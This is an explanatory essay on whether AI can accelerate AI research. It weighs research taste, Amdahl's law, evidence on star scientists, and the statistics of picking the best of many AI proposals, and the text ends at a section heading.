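# Can AI speed up AI research? Research taste, exceptional researchers and the limits of average ability

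## What would it mean for AI to speed up AI research?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. It includes inventing training methods, gathering data, writing a lot of software and testing the resulting systems. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of this work at the frontier, and they now use their own best models to help build the next ones.

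The idea of a machine that improves itself dates back to at least 1964, when I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". Self-improvement became a practical question once models could write and run working code, and companies now set target dates for it. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

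People disagree about how much AI can speed up AI research. The disagreement is mostly about what researchers call research taste, the judgement needed to decide which problems to work on, which experiments to run and what to conclude from the results. How fast AI will progress depends partly on whether AI systems can acquire this taste and how much they could achieve without it.

### One project, start to finish

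Suppose a researcher at a large laboratory wants to make training a language model cheaper. She decides to work on the training text rather than the training procedure or the code that drives the chips, because she has noticed that models seem to learn little from the last third of the text. Choosing what to work on is research taste in its broadest form. Nobody can tell her yet whether she is right, and if she is wrong, she may lose three months.

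She hypothesizes that the text comes in a bad order, with hard material too early. To test this, she plans to train pairs of small models, one on the usual order and the other on an easy-to-hard order. She has to decide how small the models can be before the results no longer predict anything about large ones, and how many times to repeat the experiment. These decisions require experimental taste, the part of research taste used to design and interpret experiments after choosing a problem.

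The next step is implementation. Someone has to write a program that sorts text by difficulty, change the training code, launch forty runs, notice that six of them crashed overnight and find the bug. A good programmer with a clear written plan could do nearly all of this without knowing why the question is interesting.

She finds that the new order helps the smallest models noticeably but the larger ones hardly at all. Plotting the curves is implementation, but interpreting them again takes taste. The gain may vanish at full scale, or her measure of difficulty may have been poor. She can drop the idea, pay for a bigger test, or recommend the change for the company's next main training run, where a mistake would be very expensive.

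*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction between two jobs at AI companies. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide how to allocate computing power, while research engineers write the code, monitor the runs and build the datasets. The distinction is blurry in practice, because some debugging takes judgement and many experimental designs are routine.

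At the end of 2026, AI does most of the implementation in the leading laboratories but little else. Much of the work goes to agents, AI models that plan and carry out many steps with tools. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, though high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's model, Claude, accounted for more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May. Since August, Claude has led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D and played some part in over 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Globes reported in *אנתרופיק מציגה* that Claude was not yet fully autonomous in any of the R&D tasks Anthropic examined. People still set the priorities. According to a summary by Anthropic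 co-founder Sam McCandlish, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), outside reviewers concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### What goes into progress

The project above used up a researcher's time, a supply of text, and experiment compute, which is the computing power a laboratory spends on testing research ideas rather than on training or serving its products. Other teams wanted the same chips that week.

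Taste determines how much a laboratory learns from its other inputs. If one researcher needs 10,000 chip-hours of tests to establish that the order of the text matters, and a colleague with a better eye for experiments needs 2,500, the colleague has a compute multiplier of four. This is one reason to expect taste to become more valuable as AI makes labour more plentiful. Agents can write the code for a thousand experiments, but the laboratory can run only as many as its chips allow. OpenAI expects that compute may hold back progress more as other bottlenecks shrink.

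A successful research project produces algorithmic progress, an improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute. If a model needed 10²⁴ arithmetic operations of training to reach a certain test score last year, and needs 2.5 × 10²³ with this year's methods, that is fourfold algorithmic progress. The laboratory can use less compute to reach the same score, or it can use the full 10²⁴ operations and get a model that would have taken 4 × 10²⁴ with the old methods. If it also doubles its training compute, the two gains multiply, and the new model is as good as one trained with the old methods on eight times the original compute.

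### Why free code does not make research free

Suppose the project took ten weeks, five spent on coding and five on everything else. If AI makes coding twice as fast, the project takes seven and a half weeks. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, it takes five and a half. Even if coding took no time at all, the other five weeks of work would remain, so the project would be only twice as fast as before.

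This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. However large *s* gets, the result never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*). Free coding gives a factor of five if coding was 80% of the job, and a tenfold gain requires AI to take over 90% of it. The unautomated remainder sets the ceiling, and in the example most of the remainder was taste.

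At Anthropic, human review became a new bottleneck as Claude produced more code, and staff using capable models came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

The calculation assumes that every project keeps the same mix of coding and thinking, but researchers can change the mix. Someone who used to think for a week before running one expensive experiment may instead try twenty cheap ones. Thomas Kwa (2026) applied standard economic models to Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In every model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output. He assumed that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be, which is doubtful, and others at METR, the nonprofit that published his note, disagree with him. The calculation's factor of two is therefore a good guide if researchers keep working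 as before, but less reliable if they reorganise their work around code that is quick to produce.

### Four claims that sound alike

Much confusion in this debate comes from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another. The mildest claim is that AI helps researchers, which hardly anyone now denies. The usual term for the resulting increase in research output is uplift.

The claim that AI can do a researcher's whole job is much stronger, because that job includes choosing the problem and interpreting mixed results as well as carrying out the forty training runs. Claude's 26% is far short of doing the whole job.

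AI raises the rate of progress if it makes models improve faster from one year to the next. Speeding up researchers does not speed up progress by the same factor, because their experiments still have to wait for the same chips. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing among its staff, or about fortyfold if that uplift was fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. Because these estimates differ by a factor of eight, people can accept the same productivity survey and still expect very different rates of progress.

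Finally, the strongest version of the claim is that AI's own contribution could keep speeding up AI progress, with no growth in human labour or compute. A laboratory that goes from one unit of progress a year to two, and stays at two, has accelerated only once. If the acceleration sustained itself, the laboratory might go on to three units a year, then five. Whether this happens depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

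One of these claims can be true when another is false. The clearest case so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Progress sped up without a fully automated researcher, since human researchers remained in control and used the models mainly as assistants, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's finding because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Conversely, AI might one day do the whole job of a researcher and progress might still level off, if each new improvement needed more compute than anyone had.

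### Three reasons for doubt, and the reply

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model* that language models are good at answering questions but poor at asking ones that nobody has thought of. On this view, AI can make new ideas by joining or adapting existing ones (recombination), but it cannot come up with an idea that introduces a concept, problem or framework absent from existing ideas (a conceptual leap).

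The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warned in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that reliance on AI could lead to scientific monocultures, in which a few methods and viewpoints crowd out the rest. In AI research, the worry is that models tend to give typical answers, and that researchers who consult them all day will drop unusual intuitions that might have proved useful.

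In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole used citations in physics to argue that a small number of scientists produce the work on which later discoveries build. If breakthroughs come from the most able researchers, then a million competent AI researchers may never achieve what one great researcher could.

Wolf's argument concerns AI's level of ability, while Messeri and Crockett's concerns the range of ideas, which could narrow even if every idea got better. The argument from the Coles' work depends on how heavily progress relies on exceptional people. Answering one of these arguments may not answer the others.

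Anthropic argues the opposite, that ability, numbers and speed will be enough. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind all current frontier models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude now does that kind of work well. Even if Claude never develops good taste, people could set the direction and leave the rest to Claude, so each person would steer far more research than before. Taste may also be a skill that models lack for a while and then pick up, as happened with explaining jokes.

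This reply depends heavily on the premise that most progress is incremental, which the essay supports with examples but no measurement. It also comes from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the answer. Anthropic concedes that more compute and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, though it considers a stall unlikely.

### What would settle it

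In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop with company researchers, officials, academics and forecasters, which led to the paper *When AI Builds AI*. Among participants with strong views, one camp expected rapid automation and very advanced AI, while the other expected slower progress and an early plateau. They often talked past each other, which *When AI Builds AI* attributes to different ideas of how automation proceeds. Evidence from inside the laboratories may not settle this disagreement for some time.

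In the "explosion" picture, AI does a growing share of the work and removes bottlenecks, and the boost to productivity rises from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond. "Fizzle" starts the same way, but the research yields too little relative to its inputs to drive further gains, so capabilities level off even as automation continues. A third picture applies Amdahl's law to a whole company. People permanently handle whatever AI cannot do, and that work limits the overall speedup. In the "expanding pie", each round of automation reveals a new kind of contribution that only humans can make, and people stay central even though progress may be very fast. The sceptical arguments about taste fit most naturally into the last two pictures.

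Each camp can explain away the other's evidence. When models in 2025 struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, one side saw a limit on their general intelligence and the other saw poor software tools that someone would soon fix. When AI takes over more tasks, optimists about speed see momentum. Sceptics can reply that these were checkable tasks, whose answers can be scored quickly and reliably, and that success on them only brings the next obstacle closer. Toner and colleagues divide the work into levels, from engineering through conducting experiments and ideation up to strategy and leadership. At the time, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and they warn that data on the highest may appear only shortly before full automation.

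Workshop participants also disagreed about how automated AI research would affect the world outside the field. Some thought it obvious that an AI able to do AI research could do most other things. Others expected a delay, since new fields may require fresh data and slow physical trial and error.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, tries to improve the evidence in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by listing what AI researchers do. It argues that forecasters extrapolate whatever is easy to measure. They extend the growth of computing power and guess how much computing power equals a top researcher, or they track the length of the tasks models can finish. But fine-tuning one small model is a different job from coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear test of success.

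Economists use the O*NET database to break American jobs into tasks, but its entry for computer research scientists is far too vague for measuring how much AI helps with AI research. Epoch's version has more than sixty tasks in six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Each task gets a rating from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works end to end with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks under close direction, and at 4 it completes most of the task while a person supervises. Epoch divided the work more finely where it calls for taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree most about those tasks.

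The ratings are the authors' own estimates, and they acknowledge that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research and that the list would miss. OpenAI's figure for high-level planning comes from sorting the text its agents produce into the six categories. Choosing a problem takes very few words, whoever does it, so planning could strongly influence the research even if it makes up a small share of the text.

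## Do breakthroughs come from a few exceptional researchers?

A good choice of problem can redirect a whole laboratory for a year, so it matters who chooses. The tail argument, built on the Coles' work, is that no number of competent researchers can replace a few exceptional ones. It starts from the fact that scientists differ enormously in how much they publish and how often others cite them. Hardly anyone disputes this, but people disagree about what causes the differences and whether they are as large in AI research.

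### How unequal research output is

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with *n* papers falls roughly as 1/*n*². For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 have two, 11 have three and one has ten. This pattern, known as Lotka's law, implies that about 60% of authors publish just once.

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, reported in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) that some scientists published at least fifty times as fast as others. He noted that people differ much less at simpler acts such as running a mile or speaking quickly.

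Citations are also very unequal. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), an informal review by a careers charity, quotes the common claim that the top 10% of scientists get five times as many citations over their careers as the other 90%. It concludes that such differences can matter a lot, but that people often oversell them.

Unequal results don't prove unequal ability, and treating them as proof can exaggerate the importance of exceptional researchers. If a thousand people each toss ten coins, at least one of them will probably get ten heads, but that person is no more likely than anyone else to do it again. The tail argument is about people who would do exceptional work again if they had to start over.

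### Why small advantages multiply

Suppose two researchers work on projects with four steps, all of which must go right. One gets each step right 80% of the time and the other 60%. The first succeeds in 0.8⁴ = 41% of her projects and the second in 0.6⁴ = 13%. Being a third better at each step makes the first researcher about three times as likely to succeed at a whole project.

Shockley explained his fiftyfold gap in this way, with eight steps instead of four. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, an essay by an ecologist, lists them: thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write up, writing adequately, profiting from criticism, submitting the paper, and persisting with the changes a journal asks for. If *p*ᵢ is a scientist's chance of clearing hurdle *i*, her rate of publishing is proportional to

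*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₈

Someone 50% better than average at all eight would publish 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much as the average scientist.

If a researcher's output is the product of many independent factors, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms and tends to follow a bell curve. Output then follows a log-normal distribution, in which most people produce little and a few produce a great deal. The publication counts Shockley studied had roughly this shape.

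Only about three of the eight hurdles depend mainly on research taste: finding the problem, recognising the result and knowing when to stop. The others require hard work, clear writing and the ability to cope with criticism. A long tail in publications therefore does not imply an equally long tail in taste. The ecologist's essay stresses that a scientist with brilliant ideas who writes very badly will publish very little, because the factors are multiplied together and one close to zero makes the whole product small.

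The calculation also assumes that one person has to complete every step alone. Several readers of the essay objected that a poor writer can find a coauthor who writes well. AI agents can fill gaps in a similar way. If an agent takes over two of the four steps in the first example, and gets each right 90% of the time whoever directs it, the stronger researcher now succeeds in 52% of her projects and the weaker one in 29%. Both do better, and the ratio between them falls from 3.2 to 1.8. The remaining gap comes entirely from the steps that people still do, so taste would explain a larger share of a smaller difference per project. The gap in total output could still grow, because a researcher who can now run five projects at once applies her judgement to all of them.

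### Ability or luck?

Luck could produce the same lopsided distribution. A scientist who has an early success attracts money, students and attention, which make the next success easier. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect, and it can give two equally able people very different careers. Since multiplied hurdles and cumulative advantage both produce a few people with enormous output, we can't tell from paper counts which one is responsible.

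*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) followed the careers of 2,887 physicists, along with scientists in other fields. After allowing for changes in how much scientists publish over their careers, the team found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Scientists tend to have their biggest hits early because they usually publish most when they are young.

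This is slightly at odds with the view, held by many researchers, that taste grows with experience. If it does, later papers should be better and the biggest hits should come late. Declining energy may cancel out improving judgement, or citations may be too crude to measure the improvement.

Random timing does not make every scientist equally likely to have a hit, however. In the model that Sinatra and colleagues built, the impact of a paper is

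impact = *Q* × *p*

where *Q* is a number specific to the scientist and *p* is luck, which varies from paper to paper but has the same distribution for everyone. A scientist with a *Q* of 3 gets three times the impact of a scientist with a *Q* of 1 if they are equally lucky. But if the first draws a *p* of 2 and the second a *p* of 10, the second has the bigger paper, by 10 to 6. Publishing more helps too, since each paper is another draw. Sinatra and colleagues found that *Q* was stable during a career, and that the model accurately predicted later citations and even prizes.

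They compared the *Q* model with one in which each paper's impact is a random draw from the impacts of all papers by all scientists. Under the random model, among scientists who had published equally often, the impact of a scientist's ordinary papers would not predict the impact of their best one. In fact, scientists whose ordinary papers have more impact also tend to have higher-impact best papers. The *Q* model reproduces this pattern because it assumes that something about each scientist persists from one paper to the next.

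It is less clear whether that something is talent. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) starts from an older model in which scientists pick a few papers at random, cite them, and copy some of their references. Papers with many citations then collect more, however good they are. The original model does not fit the physicists' careers, but an upgraded version can also explain the finding that led Sinatra and colleagues to introduce *Q*. So *Q* may partly measure how citations lead to more citations. It could also reflect a famous department, a large group of students or a fashionable subject, any of which can last a whole career.

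*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) fitted the same model of productivity, an individual factor (*Q*) and luck to creative careers outside science, and got results consistent with those for scientists. But a fixed *Q* hides changes within a career. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) notes that the *Q* model is mainly designed to explain differences between people, and proposes a model in which one person's impact can rise for a stretch of years. A laboratory that hires someone at the height of such a streak may find that their later work has less impact.

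On balance, the career data support the view that some scientists are reliably more successful than others, but they are much weaker evidence that better judgement is the cause.

### What happens when a star scientist dies

Unexpected deaths give some evidence of what would have happened without a particular scientist, which career records do not show. Nobody chooses when these deaths happen, so if the work of the scientist's colleagues changes afterwards, the death is probably the cause.

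*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied the coauthors of 112 academic stars who died prematurely and unexpectedly. The coauthors' publication rates, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. MIT News reported that in an earlier version of the study, which followed 8,220 coauthors, output fell more sharply for those whose research overlapped more with the star's. Physical and social closeness to the star mattered less. This suggests that the stars had given their coauthors ideas as well as connections.

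A loss of 5% to 8% is modest for any one coauthor, but a star may have many coauthors, and the figure leaves out the papers the star would have written.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) compared the subfields of 452 star life scientists who died early with similar subfields whose stars had lived. After a star's death, collaborators published far fewer articles in the subfield, but articles by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6% on average. These articles were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, drew on different earlier work, and were more likely to be by people new to the subfield. Outsiders seemed reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive, and the researchers concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long".

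So a star can make close colleagues more productive while keeping outsiders away. This weakens the tail argument, since stars look indispensable partly because they control what others get to try. But the newcomers entered subfields that the star had spent decades building, and the study measures only the value of the last part of a career, so it does not show that the field could have done without the star from the beginning.

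The same confusion could easily arise in an AI laboratory. If the most admired researcher also decides who gets the chips, then most of the successful projects will be ones she approved, even if her judgement is no better than that of the people she turned down.

### Would someone else have found it?

If several people make the same discovery independently, none of them was strictly necessary for it. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). In AI, several people independently worked out backpropagation between the 1960s and the 1980s. This method calculates how to adjust each connection in a neural network during training.

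These lists are a biased sample. We can easily see when two people found the same thing, but when only one person did, we cannot tell whether a second would have found it the next year or never. Even when someone else would eventually make the discovery, the delay matters. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and few people took any notice until 1900, when other botanists reached similar results. Mendel was replaceable in the sense that others found the laws without much help from him, but it took another 34 years. In a field where researchers measure progress in months, losing even two years would be a big slowdown.

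In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton suggested how genius could be compatible with simultaneous discovery. The physicist Lord Kelvin made at least 32 discoveries that other people also made, and it took 30 other scientists to match them. On this view, a genius does alone what would otherwise take many people, and so is very hard to replace even though others could make each discovery.

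Kelvin's case is weak evidence that numbers can make up for quality, because his 30 included Hermann von Helmholtz and Lord Rayleigh, who were well above average. It therefore offers only limited encouragement to anyone who hopes that a large number of AI researchers could do the work of one great one.

### How much better are the best AI researchers?

Most of this evidence comes from academic physics and biology. AI companies may differ because their experiments are expensive, results often arrive within days, and colleagues can see one another's failures as well as the published successes.

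The best-known estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Between November 2024 and March 2025, for *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there rather than the median. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast, compared with the four times they had guessed. Taste alone accounted for a factor of 3.25.

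A real company already employs some top researchers, so raising everyone to their level would help it less than the survey figure suggests. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that gain at about 2.5 times. However, leading laboratories hire very selectively, and they guess that the median researcher at one has at least three times, and possibly ten times, the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide.

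The project later asked 12 people how much better the top researcher's taste is than other researchers'. Its forecasting model, updated in December 2025, assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, or one in a thousand, has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, measured as a compute multiplier.

The survey also gave a hint about the shape of the tail. The answers implied that moving up by one standard deviation, a common unit of spread, multiplies taste by about the same factor whether one starts from the median or from the 90th percentile. If a one-in-a-thousand researcher is 3.7 times as good as the median, that factor is about 1.5. The comparison then looks like this:

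| Researcher | Taste relative to the median |
|---|---|
| Median | 1 |
| 90th percentile | about 1.7 |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.7 |

On these numbers, an exceptional researcher is only a little more than twice as good as a very good one. That advantage is valuable, but it is far smaller than Shockley's factor of fifty, and a laboratory could in principle make up for it by buying more chips. If AI can reach the level of a very good human researcher, a gap of this size would not hold it back for long.

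But the survey has only 12 answers, all of them opinions. The respondents judged colleagues by reputation, not by watching two researchers tackle the same problem with the same chips. Reputations come largely from past successes, so the survey has the same difficulty telling ability from luck. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) acknowledges that only some of the model's inputs are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

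The model also leaves out who makes the decisions, because it averages taste across a laboratory's researchers. In a laboratory of a thousand people, the top researcher would contribute only about a third of one percent of the total. But if she chooses the direction for all the others, her judgement affects every experiment the laboratory runs. A 3.7-fold difference in taste could then matter a great deal, and the laboratory's average taste would hardly matter.

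### What their pay shows

Shockley thought laboratories underpaid their best people. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* explains that a top researcher might earn 50% to 100% more than the average one while producing ten times as much. A manager who wanted the most research for the money should therefore hire the most productive researchers, even at much higher salaries.

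AI companies have since gone far beyond that. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already cited high pay for top researchers as evidence that taste varies widely. They also noted that the best researcher's salary is much further from the median than the worst researcher's is. They attributed this partly to hiring, which keeps weak researchers out.

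Such offers are good evidence that companies believe a few people are worth a great deal. Companies also have more to lose from being wrong than survey respondents do. In 2025, at least, companies with access to the best models did not think those models made top researchers redundant.

The offers are much weaker evidence about the size of the gap in ability. If a company spends $10 billion a year on experiment compute, someone who makes those experiments 2% more productive is worth $200 million a year, so a small advantage can justify a huge salary when the budget is large enough. The same person would have been worth a fraction of that in 2015, when budgets were smaller. Pay of this kind has risen with budgets, so the increase doesn't imply that the best researchers have pulled further ahead.

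A new recruit may also know which experiments failed at a rival, which can save months of work even if the recruit's judgement is no better than that of the people who ran them. Hiring someone also takes that person away from a competitor, and a famous name attracts other recruits. Some bidders will also have paid too much.

### What the tail argument needs

The tail argument limits what AI can do only if the gap between researchers is a gap in ability. If a scientist's success comes mostly from fame, connections or control of the chips, anyone who takes over the position, including a competent AI, would inherit much of the advantage. The studies of careers and of the deaths of star scientists suggest that some of the gap is ability, but they do not establish how much.

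The ability must also matter for progress in AI. If most progress is incremental, as Anthropic believes, losing its best researchers might slow the field only a little. Even for the rare big ideas, the delay would depend on how long someone else would take to find them.

Finally, the gap between ordinary and exceptional researchers is an obstacle to faster AI progress only if the best human taste is out of AI's reach. None of the evidence on inequality among human researchers bears on whether it is. Kokotajlo and Lifland even use the long tail of human ability to argue for faster progress. They see no sign that returns to taste diminish towards the top of the human range, and they guess that AI could eventually choose experiments at least a thousand times better than the best people can. If they are right, the gap indicates how much AI progress would gain from better AI judgement.

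## Can more copies or more training turn average ability into exceptional ability?

If an AI system is only an average researcher, a laboratory can still run it a thousand times and pick the best result, or train it further until it is better than average. Human researchers can't be copied or given ten thousand years of practice. The tail argument implies that copying will not be enough to produce exceptional ability, and some studies of current training methods suggest that more training may not be enough either.

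### The best of many tries

Suppose an AI proposes new training methods, and their quality follows a bell curve. Most proposals are close to the average, and only about one in 740 is more than three standard deviations above it. If the laboratory asks for *N* independent proposals and can tell which is best, the best one will on average lie about

(0.2069 × ln(ln *N*) + 0.942)⁴

standard deviations above the mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. The approximation comes from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. It gives 3.2 for a thousand tries and 4.9 for a million.

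The returns diminish quickly. Ten tries gain 1.5 standard deviations, the next 990 add 1.7, and the 999,000 after that add only 1.6.

These standard deviations measure the spread among one system's proposals, which may be much smaller than the differences between researchers. If a great researcher's ordinary idea is four of these standard deviations above the system's average, the system needs about 18,000 tries to match it once, and the researcher may have another idea in that time.

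### Similar tries and poor judges

The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, but copies of one model had the same training and probably share many blind spots. Statisticians often write such tries, as *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments* (2026) does, in the form

quality = √*ρ* × shared part + √(1 − *ρ*) × individual part

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two tries. The shared part is the same for every copy, so choosing among copies cannot improve it. Only the individual part benefits. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to get results for correlated tries from those for independent ones, and for the expected best the rule is simple: multiply the gain by √(1 − *ρ*). With a correlation of 0.9 the factor is 0.32, so the gain from a thousand tries falls from 3.2 to about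 1.0. Four independent tries would have done as well. A million tries with this correlation are worth about ten independent ones.

The laboratory also has to recognise the best proposal. If its judge's scores have a correlation of *r* with true quality, the expected gain from picking the highest-scoring proposal is *r* times what a perfect judge would get. The gain is smaller because picking the highest score selects for mistakes in a proposal's favour as well as for quality. With *r* = 0.35, the gain from a thousand tries falls to 1.1.

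| Tries | Independent, perfect judge | Correlation of 0.9 between tries | Judge with *r* = 0.35 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

The values 0.9 and 0.35 are illustrations, not measurements of any AI system. The last column probably overstates the gain, because it assumes the judge is as good at ranking near-identical proposals as very different ones. Even so, the gain from a thousand tries is smaller than the 0.56 a perfect judge would get by picking the better of two independent proposals.

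Even a good judge rarely finds the very best candidate in a large field. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* estimates that with 100 candidates, the scores need a correlation of about 0.91 with true quality for an even chance that the top scorer is the best. This matters less to a laboratory that wants one excellent idea rather than the very best one, because the top scorer will still usually be well above average.

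Better judgement often helps more than extra copies. Going from a thousand tries to a million raises the gain by half, however good the judge is, while raising the judge's quality, *r*, from 0.35 to 0.7 doubles it. Judging which proposals are promising is a large part of research taste, so a system that lacks taste cannot fully make up for it by generating more proposals.

Running more copies therefore helps most on tasks where answers are easy to check. Suppose a model finds a correct proof 1% of the time, and a program can verify proofs. With 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. The program identifies correct proofs perfectly and with little computation, which has helped AI systems produce new proofs. Proposals for training a large model are harder to check, because the only reliable test is an expensive experiment.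 A laboratory with a thousand proposals and enough chips to test ten a week needs research taste to choose which ones to test.

### Converting ability into copies

Tom Davidson, who models how AI might accelerate its own development, accepts that average researchers may be unable to match a genius, however many of them there are. He gets around this by comparing people who are closer in ability, since one can still sensibly ask how many average researchers equal someone slightly above average.

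In his worked example, one standard deviation of ability is worth as much as three times as many researchers working in parallel, and either one makes progress 1.5 times as fast. He then assumes that every further standard deviation does the same. After *s* standard deviations,

pace = 1.5ˢ, which is equivalent to 3ˢ times as many researchers

A tenfold pace requires *s* = ln 10 / ln 1.5, or about 5.7 standard deviations above the mean. That is equivalent to having about 510 times as many researchers. If ability follows a bell curve, about one person in 150 million is that far above the mean.

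Davidson uses extra researchers as a unit for measuring improvements in quality. He does not believe that 510 times as many average researchers would make progress ten times as fast. He says the method makes two unrealistic assumptions, that quality can be converted into copies and that extra copies never stop helping, and he hopes they roughly cancel out. That hope is reasonable if AI systems are getting smarter. If they only become more numerous, nothing offsets the second assumption, and the formula will overestimate the speedup.

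The conversion may also be wrong at the top of the range. All the data on what better researchers achieve come from people, so applying the factor of 1.5 beyond the best human researchers is extrapolation. The factor could be too low there, because the first system smarter than every human might find many ideas that are easy for it but that no one before could have had, an argument in which Davidson finds some merit. It could also be too high, if there is a limit to what even perfectly chosen experiments can reveal per chip.

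The inputs are uncertain too. Davidson's median assumptions implied that multiplying effective training compute (compute adjusted for better methods) by ten would make researchers' progress four times as fast. When he recalculated using the AI Futures Project's survey of laboratory researchers, progress was only 2.2 times as fast. He took this as a sign that he might have given too much weight to gains in ability.

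### Thirty copies of every researcher

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) describes interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They were asked to imagine their company gaining 30 AI copies of each person, with the same skills as the original but able to think 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much thinking, while its compute for experiments and training kept growing at the recent rate. Running the copies would not take compute away from experiments.

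The interviewees guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast:

| Researcher | Estimate | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years of progress in 4 or 5 years | 2 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 10 years in 3 or 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 10 years in 1 or 2 years | 5 to 10 |

They also disagreed about how the speed-up would change over time. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to take less than four months, a tenfold speed-up, and the rest to come much more slowly. Researcher 5 expected a threefold speed-up at first and a larger one later.

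Most of them thought that experiments would limit the company's progress. One pointed out that laboratories already have experiments waiting for chips. The copies would help most with small experiments, because most of the work in them is writing code. But results from small experiments do not always hold for large ones. One interviewee gave the example of training on human feedback, which may not improve very small language models even though it works on bigger ones.

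The most relevant disagreement among interviewees was about better-designed experiments. Two thought these would speed up the experimental part of a project by about 10% to 15%, and two others said at least twofold and perhaps four- or fivefold. One argued that many people already choose experiments very well, and that noisy results limit further improvement. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, and that the copies might find more of those. Exceptional taste adds little to competent taste if the first argument is right, but could add a great deal if the second is.

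If we treat the 900-fold increase as 900 times as many researchers, Davidson's example gives a speed-up of about 12, which is within the interviewees' range. This agreement is weak support for either figure, because thinking 30 times as fast is probably more useful than having 30 times as many colleagues to coordinate with.

Forethought found the interviewees through the interviewers' professional networks, and describes them as most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The scenario also copies everyone in the company, including its best people. The interviews therefore provide little evidence about whether average researchers could replace exceptional ones, but they do suggest that multiplying the number of good researchers many times over would speed up progress by a much smaller factor.

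### Slow corporations

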